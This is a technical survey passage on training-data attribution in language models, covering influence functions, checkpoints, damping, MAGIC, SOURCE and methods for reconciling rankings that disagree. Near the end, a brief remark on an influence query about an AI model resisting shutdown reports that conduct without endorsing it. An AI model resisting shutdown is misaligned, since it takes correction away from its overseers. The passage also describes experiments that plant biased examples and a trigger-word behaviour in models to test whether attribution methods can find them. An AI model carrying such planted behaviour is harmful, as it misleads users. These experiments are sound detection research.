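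The size of a gradient can be measured in more than one way. The methods used by Chang, Dai and Sindlinger measure it after correcting for curvature, while Ruis's team divide by the norm of the uncorrected document gradient. In the two-direction example from the damping section, the curvatures are 10 and 0.01, document A has the gradient (1, 0), and document B has (0, 0.1). With λ = 0.01 and a query gradient of (1, 0.04), B scores 0.20 and A scores 0.10 before normalisation. Dividing by the uncorrected norm raises B's score to 2.0 and leaves A's at 0.10. Dividing by the curvature-corrected norm instead puts A ahead, by 0.32 to 0.28.

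A single paper can contain two rankings. Ruis and colleagues used scores without document normalisation to study how influence was spread across the corpus. Before examining the top documents, they divided each score by the document's gradient norm and sorted again, so anyone checking their examples needs the second ranking.

### Choosing and combining layers

Many teams save computation by computing gradients for only some of a model's layers. Ruis and colleagues used only the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues did, while Chang and colleagues used everything except the token embeddings, which represent each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. Scores based only on the embeddings strongly favour documents that share vocabulary with the query, because a text produces embedding gradients only for the tokens it contains. Under such scores, a document that shares no tokens with the query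 gets zero, even if it expresses the same idea.

Yeh and colleagues had earlier recommended the embeddings, arguing that gradients from different training examples cancel out more in later layers, which makes the scores there less informative. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found that cancellation was an unreliable guide to which layers to use and that middle attention layers gave better results. They added noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence and retrained. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

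They also tested different ways of combining layers. Suppose document A scores 10, −1 and −1 in three layers, while B scores 1 in each. A has the higher total, 8 to 3, but B ranks higher in two of the three layers. Combining ranks or votes often worked better than the usual average. The rank and vote methods also ignored validation examples that the model got wrong, so part of the gain may have come from this change of queries.

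These results concern finding bad examples in fine-tuning data with TracIn, cosine similarity and DataInf, so they may not apply to pretraining or EK-FAC. Ranks also discard how large the scores are. With a block-diagonal curvature matrix, the layers' scores add up to the predicted change in the measured quantity, but their ranks do not.

### Selecting candidates and sorting the scores

The number of competing documents can change how good a method looks. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on finding sentences that state a fact. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.1 if the first correct one is always tenth. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the poor result largely to three weaknesses that the small candidate pool had hidden: the quantity TRAK measures,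 the way it corrects the gradients and its lack of normalisation.

Random sampling avoids favouring particular words, but it leaves out most of the corpus. The grammar tests used five million sentences from a training set of 146 million, about 3.4%. A simple random sample this size has about a 70% chance of containing none of the ten most influential sentences. If two teams drew separate samples, each sentence on one team's list would have a 3.4% chance of being in the other's sample, so the lists would hardly overlap even if the scores were identical. A second team therefore needs the identifiers of the sampled documents as well as the sampling rule.

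Researchers can also enrich a sample with relevant documents. For the factual tests, Sindlinger and colleagues added every relevant sentence to a fixed random sample, while their grammar samples kept the corpus's original proportions. They would probably have found a smaller share of top-ten results mentioning both entities if they had ranked the whole corpus.

The final choice is whether to sort by signed score or by absolute size. In the one-parameter model from the first section, documents 1, 2 and 6 have scores of −4, −2 and 6. Sorting by signed score gives the order 6, 2, 1, while sorting by absolute size gives 6, 1, 2 and moves the most harmful document from last place to second. An absolute ranking suits someone looking for strong effects in either direction, but readers could mistake its harmful documents for helpful ones. Ruis and colleagues looked at both ends of the signed ranking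 and found that code was over-represented at each end for reasoning questions. A list of only the helpful documents would not have shown that code was also over-represented among the harmful ones.

### Fixing the queries in advance

A team that chooses its queries after seeing the lists can make chance results look like a pattern. Suppose each query has a 5% chance of producing a strikingly relevant top document by luck. If the team tries 20 independent queries, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one such document. Reporting only that query would greatly overstate how well the method works. Scores are also more reliable for some queries than for others, as Basu and colleagues found with test images.

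Rules for excluding queries can affect results as much as deliberate selection. Sindlinger and colleagues tried two rules for deciding whether a model had got a sentence pair right. One used each sentence's total log-probability, and the other divided it by length. Switching to the length-adjusted rule reduced the reflexive queries from 354 to 222 and raised K-FAC's top-ten recovery from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, it reduced the queries from 33 to 8 and lowered recovery from 51% to 28%. The influence scores were the same under both rules, and K-FAC remained the best method, so the comparison between methods was more robust than the recovery percentages.

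Publishing the full set of queries and the exclusion rule before computing any scores prevents this kind of selection. A second team needs the full set anyway to reproduce TrackStar's rankings, because removing some queries can change the rankings for the others. TrackStar includes the queries' gradients in its curvature matrix to reduce the effect of features the queries share, such as a common template. Dai and colleagues also split their sentence pairs at random, using one part to rank the documents and the other to test the retrained models.

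Readers can also introduce bias. Kowal and colleagues warn that people looking for a pattern in top-ranked examples may miss some patterns and see others because they expect them. One safeguard is to mix the top documents with random ones of similar length and ask readers to judge the relevance of each document without knowing which are which.

A fixed set of queries should include paraphrases, because a ranking may depend heavily on wording. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, at least 96% of the relevant sentences that K-FAC retrieved for reflexive queries contained the same pronoun as the query. Changing "himself" to "themselves" in a query would probably replace most of these sentences, even though the grammatical rule is the same.

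*PRSM* (2025) describes a way to measure this sensitivity in image search by comparing each pair of rankings from an original query and two paraphrases. The same comparison would work for influence rankings, using top-k overlap and keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. It is best to paraphrase only the prompt, since a reworded answer may be one the model would rarely give, and its loss would then measure something else.

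Paraphrases are more informative alongside control queries that look similar but ask for something different. Ruis and colleagues used questions that resembled their reasoning problems but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between documents' scores for the two kinds of question. If a query's top ten documents include six from a paraphrase's top ten but only one from a control's, the ranking mostly follows the meaning of the question. If they include six from each, the wording or format probably explains the overlap.

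## Choosing the checkpoint and allowing for randomness in training

An influence score describes the model at one checkpoint, because the query gradient, the document gradients and the curvature all depend on the model's parameters. Most teams use the final checkpoint. A score computed there does not show when a document mattered, and it can miss a document that the model has already finished learning from. A second training run on the same corpus would end with different parameters, and perhaps a different ranking. A team therefore has to decide whether its ranking is meant to describe one trained model or the models that training on the corpus tends to produce.

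### The final checkpoint is not always the best

Wang and colleagues treated the checkpoint as another setting to tune. They computed scores from models saved after different numbers of epochs and compared the LDS. Epoch 5 was the best choice for the small network trained on MNIST but a poor one for the ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2. Later checkpoints sometimes had a lower LDS than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found this counter-intuitive because the influence formula assumes a fully trained model, and they left the explanation open.

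Damping may be part of the reason influence estimates change between checkpoints. In a classifier with two classes, the curvature of an example's loss with respect to the model's raw output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the curvature falls from 0.25 to 0.001. A damping term λ of 0.01 is small compared with 0.25 but ten times 0.001. A team that keeps λ fixed while moving to a later checkpoint may therefore damp its scores far more heavily without meaning to.

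The LDS measures how well influence scores predict the behaviour of retrained models, so a higher LDS is not enough to decide which checkpoint to use. Someone who wants to know what supports a deployed model's current behaviour needs scores computed from the deployed weights, even if scores from epoch 5 predict the results of retraining better.

### A document can help at one stage and harm at another

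Lee and colleagues tracked how influence changed during training in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. While it was separating animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example raised its loss on the sparrow. Influence peaked around these transitions.

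Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. The match is partly due to selection, because Lee and colleagues displayed the sampler settings that matched retraining best, but a separate mathematical derivation gave the same pattern. They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the network learn about the cat most, while removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt that learning most.

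Their explanation uses the covariance between the document's loss and the query's loss, as in Bayesian influence functions. During a transition, some of the sampled parameter settings belong to the old solution and some to the new one. If π is the share that belongs to the new solution, then

covariance = average covariance within the two solutions + π(1 − π) × (change in document loss) × (change in query loss)

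Suppose the covariance is −0.1 within each solution, so the document is harmful in both, and the new solution lowers both losses by 1. At π = 0.5, the extra term is 0.25 and the total is +0.15, so the document counts as helpful. At π = 0.95, the total is about −0.05, so it counts as harmful again. A checkpoint saved during a transition can therefore give a score with the opposite sign from checkpoints saved before or after it.

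Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia-14M. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, had a positive influence on each other very early in training, then a negative one as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to rise by step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps and then fell. These figures are averages over classes of token in a very small model. They do not show how many documents would leave a top-ten list if a team switched checkpoints.

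Timing also mattered when Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to repeated patterns, which language models copy with components called induction heads. The extra weight sped up the formation of these heads much more when they were starting to form than it did earlier.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about induction heads. They scored the training data that Pythia models saw while the heads were forming and found that the influential samples were spread evenly over that period. They also replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400–1,500 with influential samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three sets strengthened the heads more than random replacements did.

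The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues changed which part of training the samples came from but kept the time of insertion fixed, whereas Lee and colleagues changed when the model received the extra weight. Together, the results suggest that the model's stage of training matters more than a document's original place in the corpus.

A document can have a score at an early checkpoint even if the model had not yet seen it. Lee and colleagues interpret the score as the effect of introducing the document if it comes later in the data, and as the effect of changing its weight if the model has already seen it.

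### How SOURCE combines segments of training

Unrolled differentiation takes timing into account by following a document's effect through every training step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write it as a rule for updating r, the shift in the parameters per unit of weight taken away from the document. For plain stochastic gradient descent, each step applies

r ← (I − ηH)r + (η/B) × (document gradient)

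where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and H is the curvature on the current batch. The last term applies only when the batch contains the document. The −ηHr term shrinks the existing shift in directions that curve upwards, so later training partly undoes the document's earlier effect.

SOURCE saves computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and the document's gradient as constant within each one. It estimates both from saved checkpoints. For a segment of K steps, it does two things along a direction with curvature μ:

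- It multiplies the shift left over from earlier segments by exp(−ηKμ).
- It adds the document's gradient multiplied by (1 − exp(−ηKμ))/μ, apart from a constant that is the same for every document.

After the last segment, it multiplies the total shift by the query gradient to get the score.

Suppose training has two segments, with ηK = 10 in each. A document has a gradient of 1 in the first segment and 0 in the second, because the model has learned it by then. Along a direction with curvature 1, the shift is about 1 after the first segment and 0.00005 after the second. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, the shift is 9.5 after the first segment and 8.6 after the second. A score computed from the final checkpoint would be zero in both directions, so it would miss the lasting effect in the low-curvature direction.

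Lee and colleagues warn that if a document helps during one segment of training and harms during another, its contributions may cancel in the total. A total near zero may correctly predict the effect of removing the document from the whole run, but it would not show that the document drove a particular stage. A team that wants to know about stages should report each segment's contribution as well as the total. A second team trying to reproduce the ranking also needs the number of segments and their boundaries, since a segment that spans a transition averages over two kinds of behaviour.

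### What is lost when a developer releases only the final weights

An outsider who has the final weights and the corpus can compute ordinary influence scores and test them against the PBRF, but cannot run SOURCE or TracIn, which need earlier checkpoints and the learning rates. Exact unrolled differentiation also needs the order of the data, the initial parameters and the optimiser's settings. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score means that a document never mattered or that the model learned it early. They also cannot measure how much the model would have changed with further training, which causes the non-convergence gap.

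Public checkpoints can be too far apart to show when a model learned something. Pythia's developers released checkpoints throughout training, but both Lee's team and Chen's found them too sparse to follow the formation of induction heads, so each team trained its own copies and saved checkpoints more often. Chen's team followed the published settings, data order and random seeds. Lee's team used a different data order and different hardware, and point out that theirs was not the same training run. Their results therefore show when a new model learned something, which may differ from when the original did.

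### Predicting a distribution instead of one model

Influence scores computed from every checkpoint of one training run still describe only that run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional attribution, which aims to predict how removing a document would change the distribution of a model's outputs over many training runs.

A team must then choose how to measure the difference between two distributions. Mean influence uses the change in the average output, and variance influence uses the change in the spread. Wasserstein influence uses the distance between the whole distributions. When each output is a single number, the team calculates this distance by sorting both sets of outputs, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the differences.

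Suppose a query's loss is 2 in each of four runs. Without document A, all four losses are 2.3. Without document B, they are 1, 1, 3 and 3. Removing A changes the mean by 0.3, while removing B leaves it the same, so A is more influential by the mean criterion. The Wasserstein distances are 0.3 for A and 1 for B, so B is more influential by that criterion. These numbers are exact, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of target.

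Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression task with one input. The most influential training point was x₃₀ by the mean criterion and x₃₁ by the Wasserstein criterion. Removing x₃₁ moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output without changing its mean much, and retraining confirmed this.

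To make such predictions without retraining on the reduced data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data, estimate the shift r for each, and compare the outputs before and after applying it. The LDS already tests something close to mean influence, especially when the tester averages several retrained models for each subset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS that use other measures of difference.

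The distributional view also changes how to interpret poor matches with leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the effect of one document is often too small to detect against the variation between runs, so a low correlation does not show that the estimate is wrong. Suppose the query loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs and removing a document raises its mean by 0.001. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level would take about 39,000 independent runs with the document and as many without it.

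### Influence functions without convexity

The same work gives a new justification for the influence formula. Schioppa and colleagues had already shown that the formula does not need a convex loss, but they had not shown that training would end at the point the formula predicts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the training process and prove that, if training settles at a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence formula, apart from any shift along flat directions.

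This follows from the update rule for r. Averaged over batches, r stops changing when the curvature multiplied by r equals the document's gradient, up to a constant factor. For example, if the curvature along some direction is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, r settles at 2, where the pull back towards zero (0.5 × 2) balances the push from the document. Solving for r in every direction gives the inverse Hessian multiplied by the gradient. This result depends only on the curvature where training ends, so it holds however many other minima the loss has.

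The proof requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the parameters could still travel any distance. Training must also approach the minimum fast enough. The minimum may have flat directions, but the document's gradient must have no component along them, or r would grow without limit. A shift that built up along those directions earlier in training may remain, and the influence formula leaves it out.

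In a regression task predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the changes predicted by the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training. The query gradients had almost no component in the flat directions, so the missing part made little difference. This supports the theorem in a small model trained close to a minimum. Developers of language models usually stop training earlier, when the theorem doesn't guarantee how well the formula works.

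Even if two training runs both converge, they may settle at different minima, each with its own Hessian and gradients. The influence formula can then be correct for both models and still give different rankings of the training examples.

### Influence as a statistical test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines a document's influence by how easily someone could tell, from the results of training, whether the training data included it. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained on all the data, and the alternative is that the developer left the document out. The more the two distributions of results overlap, the less influential the document is.

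Their example shows why randomness in training can leave no single correct ranking of documents. Removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who plans to retrain once and wants a reliable improvement should remove the first document. A developer who plans to train ten models and keep the best may prefer to remove the second, because there is a 65% chance that at least one model will get the larger gain.

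Panda and colleagues prove that, if training consists of many similar small steps, the test becomes equivalent to distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. They get a single order by ranking documents by μ. If μ is 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the removal only 26% of the time. The ambiguity disappears because the result assumes bell curves, which do not describe a rare, large gain. The stages that Lee and colleagues observed also give reason to doubt that all training steps are similar enough.

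Estimating μ by retraining would take hundreds of runs. The f-INE algorithm instead uses one training run. At many points in that run, it records how well the query gradient aligns with batches that contain the document and with batches that do not. It uses an auxiliary model to remove trends that the measurements share.

In one test, Panda and colleagues swapped two images in the MNIST training order and left the rest unchanged. Existing methods gave one of the images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. This need not be an estimation error, since the scores should differ if the image had a larger effect in the run where it came early. In that case, the scores would be right for each model but would not reliably describe the dataset.

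For a larger test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B three times with different random seeds on instructions that included 50 planted examples biased against Joe Biden, then repeated the test with examples about abortion. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores varied 64% less between runs than those of LESS, a method based on average gradient similarity. f-INE was also more accurate at finding the planted examples about Biden, with more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS.

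### Is retraining itself stable?

An estimate can be more stable than the effect it is meant to measure. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested for this by measuring the noise in leave-one-out retraining and in several estimators. They trained a small convolutional network on 150 MNIST images or 500 CIFAR-10 images. In each test they varied either the initial parameters or the make-up of the batches, using ten training runs and the last five checkpoints from each.

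For each pair of one training image and one test image, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The table shows the average p-values. If no image had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5.

| Dataset | What varied | Retraining | Influence functions | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
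| MNIST | Batches | 0.025 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Changing the initial parameters added more noise than changing the batches. On MNIST with different initial parameters, the cosine scores were highly consistent even though the retraining effects were not, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. In that setting, none of the estimators' average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for pairs whose effects are large compared with the noise, which were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

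The CIFAR-10 average of 0.692 suggests that the test was too conservative. It compared every model trained without an image with every model trained on the full set, even when the two started from different parameters. Comparing only models that started from the same parameters would remove much of the variation and might reveal smaller effects. But it would measure just the effect of removing the image when the rest of the training run stays the same.

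### Two recent tests with different results

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from its own responses, called rollouts. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B by rewarding some early responses that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", which the model had learned to associate with the prompt "frobnitz". A good attribution method should link the behaviour to those rewarded responses. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining weakened the behaviour on all three seeds, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect.

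In the main experiment, Nautiyal repeated the whole training process with three seeds. At step 100 of each run, Nautiyal generated new responses and tested whether a method ranked those with the planted word above others from the same group. A score of 0.5 means the ranking was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. One method used the direction of each response's gradient. A control used only the gradient's size and no information about the behaviour. The results below are adjusted for each response's fluency, as measured by the model.

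| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size only | Final model's rate of planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 | 70% |

The direction of the gradient appeared to identify the behaviour with seed 1 but not with seed 0, so a team that ran only one seed could reach either conclusion. But the difference may not come from training. When Nautiyal generated another set of responses from the seed 1 checkpoint, the result for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly better than chance. The confidence intervals for each set did not include this variation because they covered only the responses already generated.

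This test has limited bearing on rankings of pretraining documents. It used gradient similarity without a curvature correction, and it scored new responses because the training logs did not keep the original text. In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, each run also generates its own training data, so two runs have no common list of documents to rank, and a replication can look only for a shared pattern. Nautiyal found one. On all three seeds, the gradient for the planted word aligned with a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses.

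Chen and colleagues report much greater stability. They used EK-FAC to rank training samples by their influence on an attention head, and the top samples remained highly consistent across random seeds. They say they checked for "incidental randomness in the pipeline" but do not specify whether they trained new models. If the seeds affected only the scoring, for example through the random sequences used to test the head, the result shows that estimation noise was small for one trained model. If the seeds covered new training runs, the result is evidence that the ranking carries over between models. The result therefore does not contradict Nautiyal's.

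The choice of query may also have helped. Chen and colleagues measured a general copying ability, averaged over many random sequences, and a large share of the training data contributes to it. Noise is less likely to average out when the query is about one sentence or one fact.

### Claims about a model and claims about a corpus

The claim that a passage supports this model's reply is about one trained model. To check it, a second team should keep the model's parameters fixed and repeat only the scoring, because a different ranking from a newly trained model would not refute it. If the claim is about retraining, the closest comparison uses the same initial parameters and batches and changes only the document's weight in the training loss. Even then, a long run may end at a different minimum.

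The claim that training on this corpus tends to make this passage influential is about many possible models, so it needs scores from several independent training runs. The team should report the average score and its spread, or the share of runs in which the passage reaches the top ten. Averaging over checkpoints from one run is not a substitute, because they share the same starting point and data order.

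A team that trains more than one model should score each of them more than once, to separate randomness in scoring from randomness in training. Suppose a passage scores 5.1 and 4.9 on one model, using different random seeds for the scoring, and 1.1 and 0.9 on another. Scoring the same model again changes the result by 0.2, while switching models changes the average by 4. More computation on the first model would make its score more precise but would not show how the passage scores on the second. If the scores were instead 5 and 1 on each model, the team would need more precise estimates before it could tell whether the training runs differ.

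Some claims about a corpus concern what a kind of text tends to do, not the effects of particular documents. Chen and colleagues found that highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML, helped induction heads form. They extracted patterns from the most influential samples for a 14-million-parameter model and generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text to the training data strengthened the heads in all four model sizes they tested, up to 160 million parameters. In the largest model, this text raised the score for copying behaviour by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on that model's own influential samples.

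Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so most rankings for those models support only claims about a single model. Training many small models on the same corpus can show which patterns recur at that scale, but not whether they recur in a much larger model. The top documents for the shutdown query, for example, changed between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues' ranking can therefore support a claim about why one model gave its reply, but a claim that science fiction generally teaches assistants to resist being shut down would need evidence from other training runs.

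## Finding out why two rankings disagree

Two rankings of the same documents can differ because of numerical noise, because the teams estimated different quantities, or because at least one team estimated its quantity badly. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to test for each one, starting with the test that takes the least compute.

### Rerun both pipelines, then align them

Each team first repeats its own pipeline with identical settings, then with new random seeds for the scoring. If team A's reruns share nine of their top ten documents, and so do team B's, but the two teams' lists share only three, noise is too small to explain the disagreement. If A's own reruns shared only three, A would have to average several runs or raise the numerical precision before comparing its list with anyone else's.

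Noise from rounding and other hardware effects is usually a minor cause of disagreement. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that follow a document's effect through the training steps. It separated hardware errors from those caused by mismatched settings and mathematical approximations, and found the hardware errors relatively small. Rounding can matter more when compressed gradients are stored at half precision, as the diffusion experiments with TRAK showed.

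The teams then align the query, checkpoint, candidate documents and λ by having B adopt A's settings one at a time and record the top-k overlap after each change. If the overlap jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 when B adopts A's λ, damping explains most of the disagreement. The effect of one setting can depend on another, so A should also adopt B's settings one at a time to see whether the same change matters.

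Two teams with matching settings may still have different counterfactuals in mind. Rege (2026) argues in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that this difference usually explains disagreements about systems that generate their own training data, more than the quality of the estimates does. Rege asks teams to state what they perturb, what happens to later data, and which outcome they measure. In reinforcement learning, one team might remove an early response and keep the later ones fixed, while another lets the altered model generate new ones. Rege gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. With a fixed corpus, the later data stay the same, but the teams still have to agree whether they are removing a document from the whole run or from a single training step.

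### Which choices change the target

If the rankings match after the settings are aligned, one of those settings caused the disagreement. Whether that setting introduced an error often depends on what the team meant to estimate.

| Choice | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query text and measured quantity | Changes the target | A different loss responds to different documents |
| Normalisation | Changes the target | The score is no longer a predicted change in loss |
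| Checkpoint | Can do either | It is part of the PBRF's definition, but only an ingredient in an estimate of retraining |
| Damping λ | Can do either | Same reason as for the checkpoint |
| Candidate documents | Can do either | A sample defines a smaller ranking, but omits documents from a ranking of the whole corpus |
| Layers covered | Can do either | Leaving out layers is exact if the target holds them fixed |
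| Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian | Can do either | It is exact for the PBRF but not for the shift in the training minimum |
| Stopping the solver early | Can do either | It acts as extra damping, but leaves an error if the target uses the stated λ |
| Training seed | Can do either | It defines the target for one model, but adds noise to an average over runs |
| K-FAC or EK-FAC instead of the full Gauss-Newton matrix | Adds estimation error | It discards curvature that the target includes |
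| Random projection of gradients | Adds estimation error | It loses information about the documents |
| Assuming the wrong optimiser | Adds estimation error | The formula follows steps that training did not take |
| Numerical precision and scoring seeds | Adds estimation error | They change the computation but not the question |

### Improve each estimate

Once the settings match, both teams should be solving the same equation. A team with an iterative solver can keep doubling the number of steps until its top ten stops changing. A team with EK-FAC can refine its answer with a method such as ASTRA. Hong and colleagues found that better curvature approximations generally gave better influence scores.

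If the lists converge, estimation error caused the disagreement. If only A's list changes, and it moves towards B's, A's estimate was less accurate. If both lists stop changing but still differ, the teams have overlooked a difference in settings or one pipeline has a bug, because exact solutions to the same equation must match.

Two rankings can also agree closely and both be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. Many methods that follow the training steps assume plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers mostly use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to account for this, and compared it with the standard version by removing a training example from a single step and continuing the run. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was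 0.432 with the standard version and 0.825 with AdamW-influence.

### Compare both rankings with the PBRF, then with retraining

Many teams, including Dai and colleagues, interpret their scores as approximations of the PBRF, so the PBRF is a fair test of those scores. It is best to pick the documents on which the two lists disagree most, plus some random ones. For each document, the tester minimises the PBRF objective directly and measures the change in the query loss. There are three informative outcomes:

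- If only one ranking matches the PBRF they both claim to estimate, the other contains estimation error.
- If each ranking matches the PBRF for its own settings, the teams estimated different targets and neither result refutes the other.
- If neither ranking matches, the curvature approximation or the straight-line assumption has failed in both.

Retraining comes last because it takes the most compute and because a mismatch with it has several possible causes. If both rankings match the PBRF but not retraining, they estimate local effects accurately, and better curvature approximations will not make them predict the effects of removal. If one ranking predicts retraining better, it is the better choice for questions about removal, even if the other is closer to the PBRF. If two retrained models that differ only in their seeds disagree as much as the rankings do, the test is inconclusive without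 more runs. The testers also need to decide whether they are predicting the result of one fixed run or, as in distributional attribution, the results of many.

### An exact derivative for one training run

For a fixed run, MAGIC provides a much stronger reference than other influence estimates. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same model. The query loss then depends only on the weight of each training document, and MAGIC calculates its exact derivative with respect to those weights:

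1. It trains the model and saves enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step.
2. It calculates the gradient of the query loss at the end of training.
3. It works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, it calculates how a little more weight on each document in the batch would have changed the final query loss, then carries the gradient back to the state before that step.
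4. It adds up each document's contributions. Reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removing the document.

The one-parameter model shows how MAGIC's estimate can differ from an ordinary influence score. The training documents are 1, 2 and 6, and the query is 5. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps, each moving θ against the average gradient by half its size, so it ends at θ = 2.25. Document 2 pulled θ upwards in both steps, and MAGIC predicts that removing it would raise the query loss by 0.69. Repeating the two steps with its weight set to zero raises the loss by 0.89. The influence formula at θ = 2.25, without damping, predicts that removing the document would lower the loss by 0.23, because θ has passed 2 and the document would pull it back down. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but their predictions have opposite signs because the formula leaves out the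 document's effect earlier in the run.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed larger subsets, up to 20% of the data, because the derivative it uses describes small changes in weight.

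The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, but developers can often find a variant that is. They can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, though the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

### What the GPT-2 comparison shows

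Quirke and colleagues wrote Bergson's version of MAGIC and included it in the GPT-2 test from the first section. They fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and followed Ilyas and Engstrom's settings but had to choose the batch size and a sensitive optimiser constant themselves. The table gives each method's LDS with a 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Part of training it uses | LDS |
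|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | Final checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

MAGIC's near-perfect score rules out retraining noise and interactions between documents as the main reason for the other methods' low scores. The effect of removing data from this run was well defined, so most of the gap must arise because the other methods use approximations or estimate something else.

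We can't tell from the table how much each of these contributes. EK-FAC, for instance, uses nothing from earlier in the run, so even a perfect estimate of the PBRF could score poorly. A result in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) suggests that averaging also matters. The paper compared EK-FAC scores averaged over ten GPT-2 models with outputs averaged over five retrainings per subset, and found an LDS of 0.464, well above the 0.257 in the table. The training set-ups differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but EK-FAC may be better at predicting what models tend to do than what one particular model will do.

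None of this settles how predictable influence is in pretraining. Fine-tuning makes relatively small changes to a model that already works, whereas pretraining starts from random parameters, uses higher learning rates and takes far more steps. Deng and colleagues found that higher learning rates and longer runs made straight-line predictions less accurate. For a small MNIST network, AdamW-influence's correlation with the actual effects fell from 0.786 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.205 at 0.001, and it was lowest for examples from early in training. Schioppa and colleagues had also found that small differences can grow exponentially as training continues.

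MAGIC would also take too much compute. Each query takes three to five times as much as training the model, so 50 queries would take at least 150 times as much. But for a single query on a small model, MAGIC can be faster than EK-FAC or TRAK.

### The checks in dattri-LLM

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include a fidelity test on larger models with *dattri-LLM*, a second attribution library. They continued the pretraining of three language models on 512 short passages from WikiText. They then removed 50 of the passages one at a time, repeated the run each time with everything else unchanged, and measured the loss on 64 other passages. To detect the small effect of removing one passage, they used 32-bit numbers and turned off the random parts of training.

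The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes. The last column gives the time to score all 64 queries on GPT-2. A dash means the method needed more than one large GPU or more than a terabyte of disk.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | – | – | 1,137 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – | 1,265 |
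| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – | 846 |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 gradient entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 28 |
| EK-FAC in Bergson | 0.681 | 0.432 | – | 171 |
| EK-FAC in dattri-LLM | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 17 |
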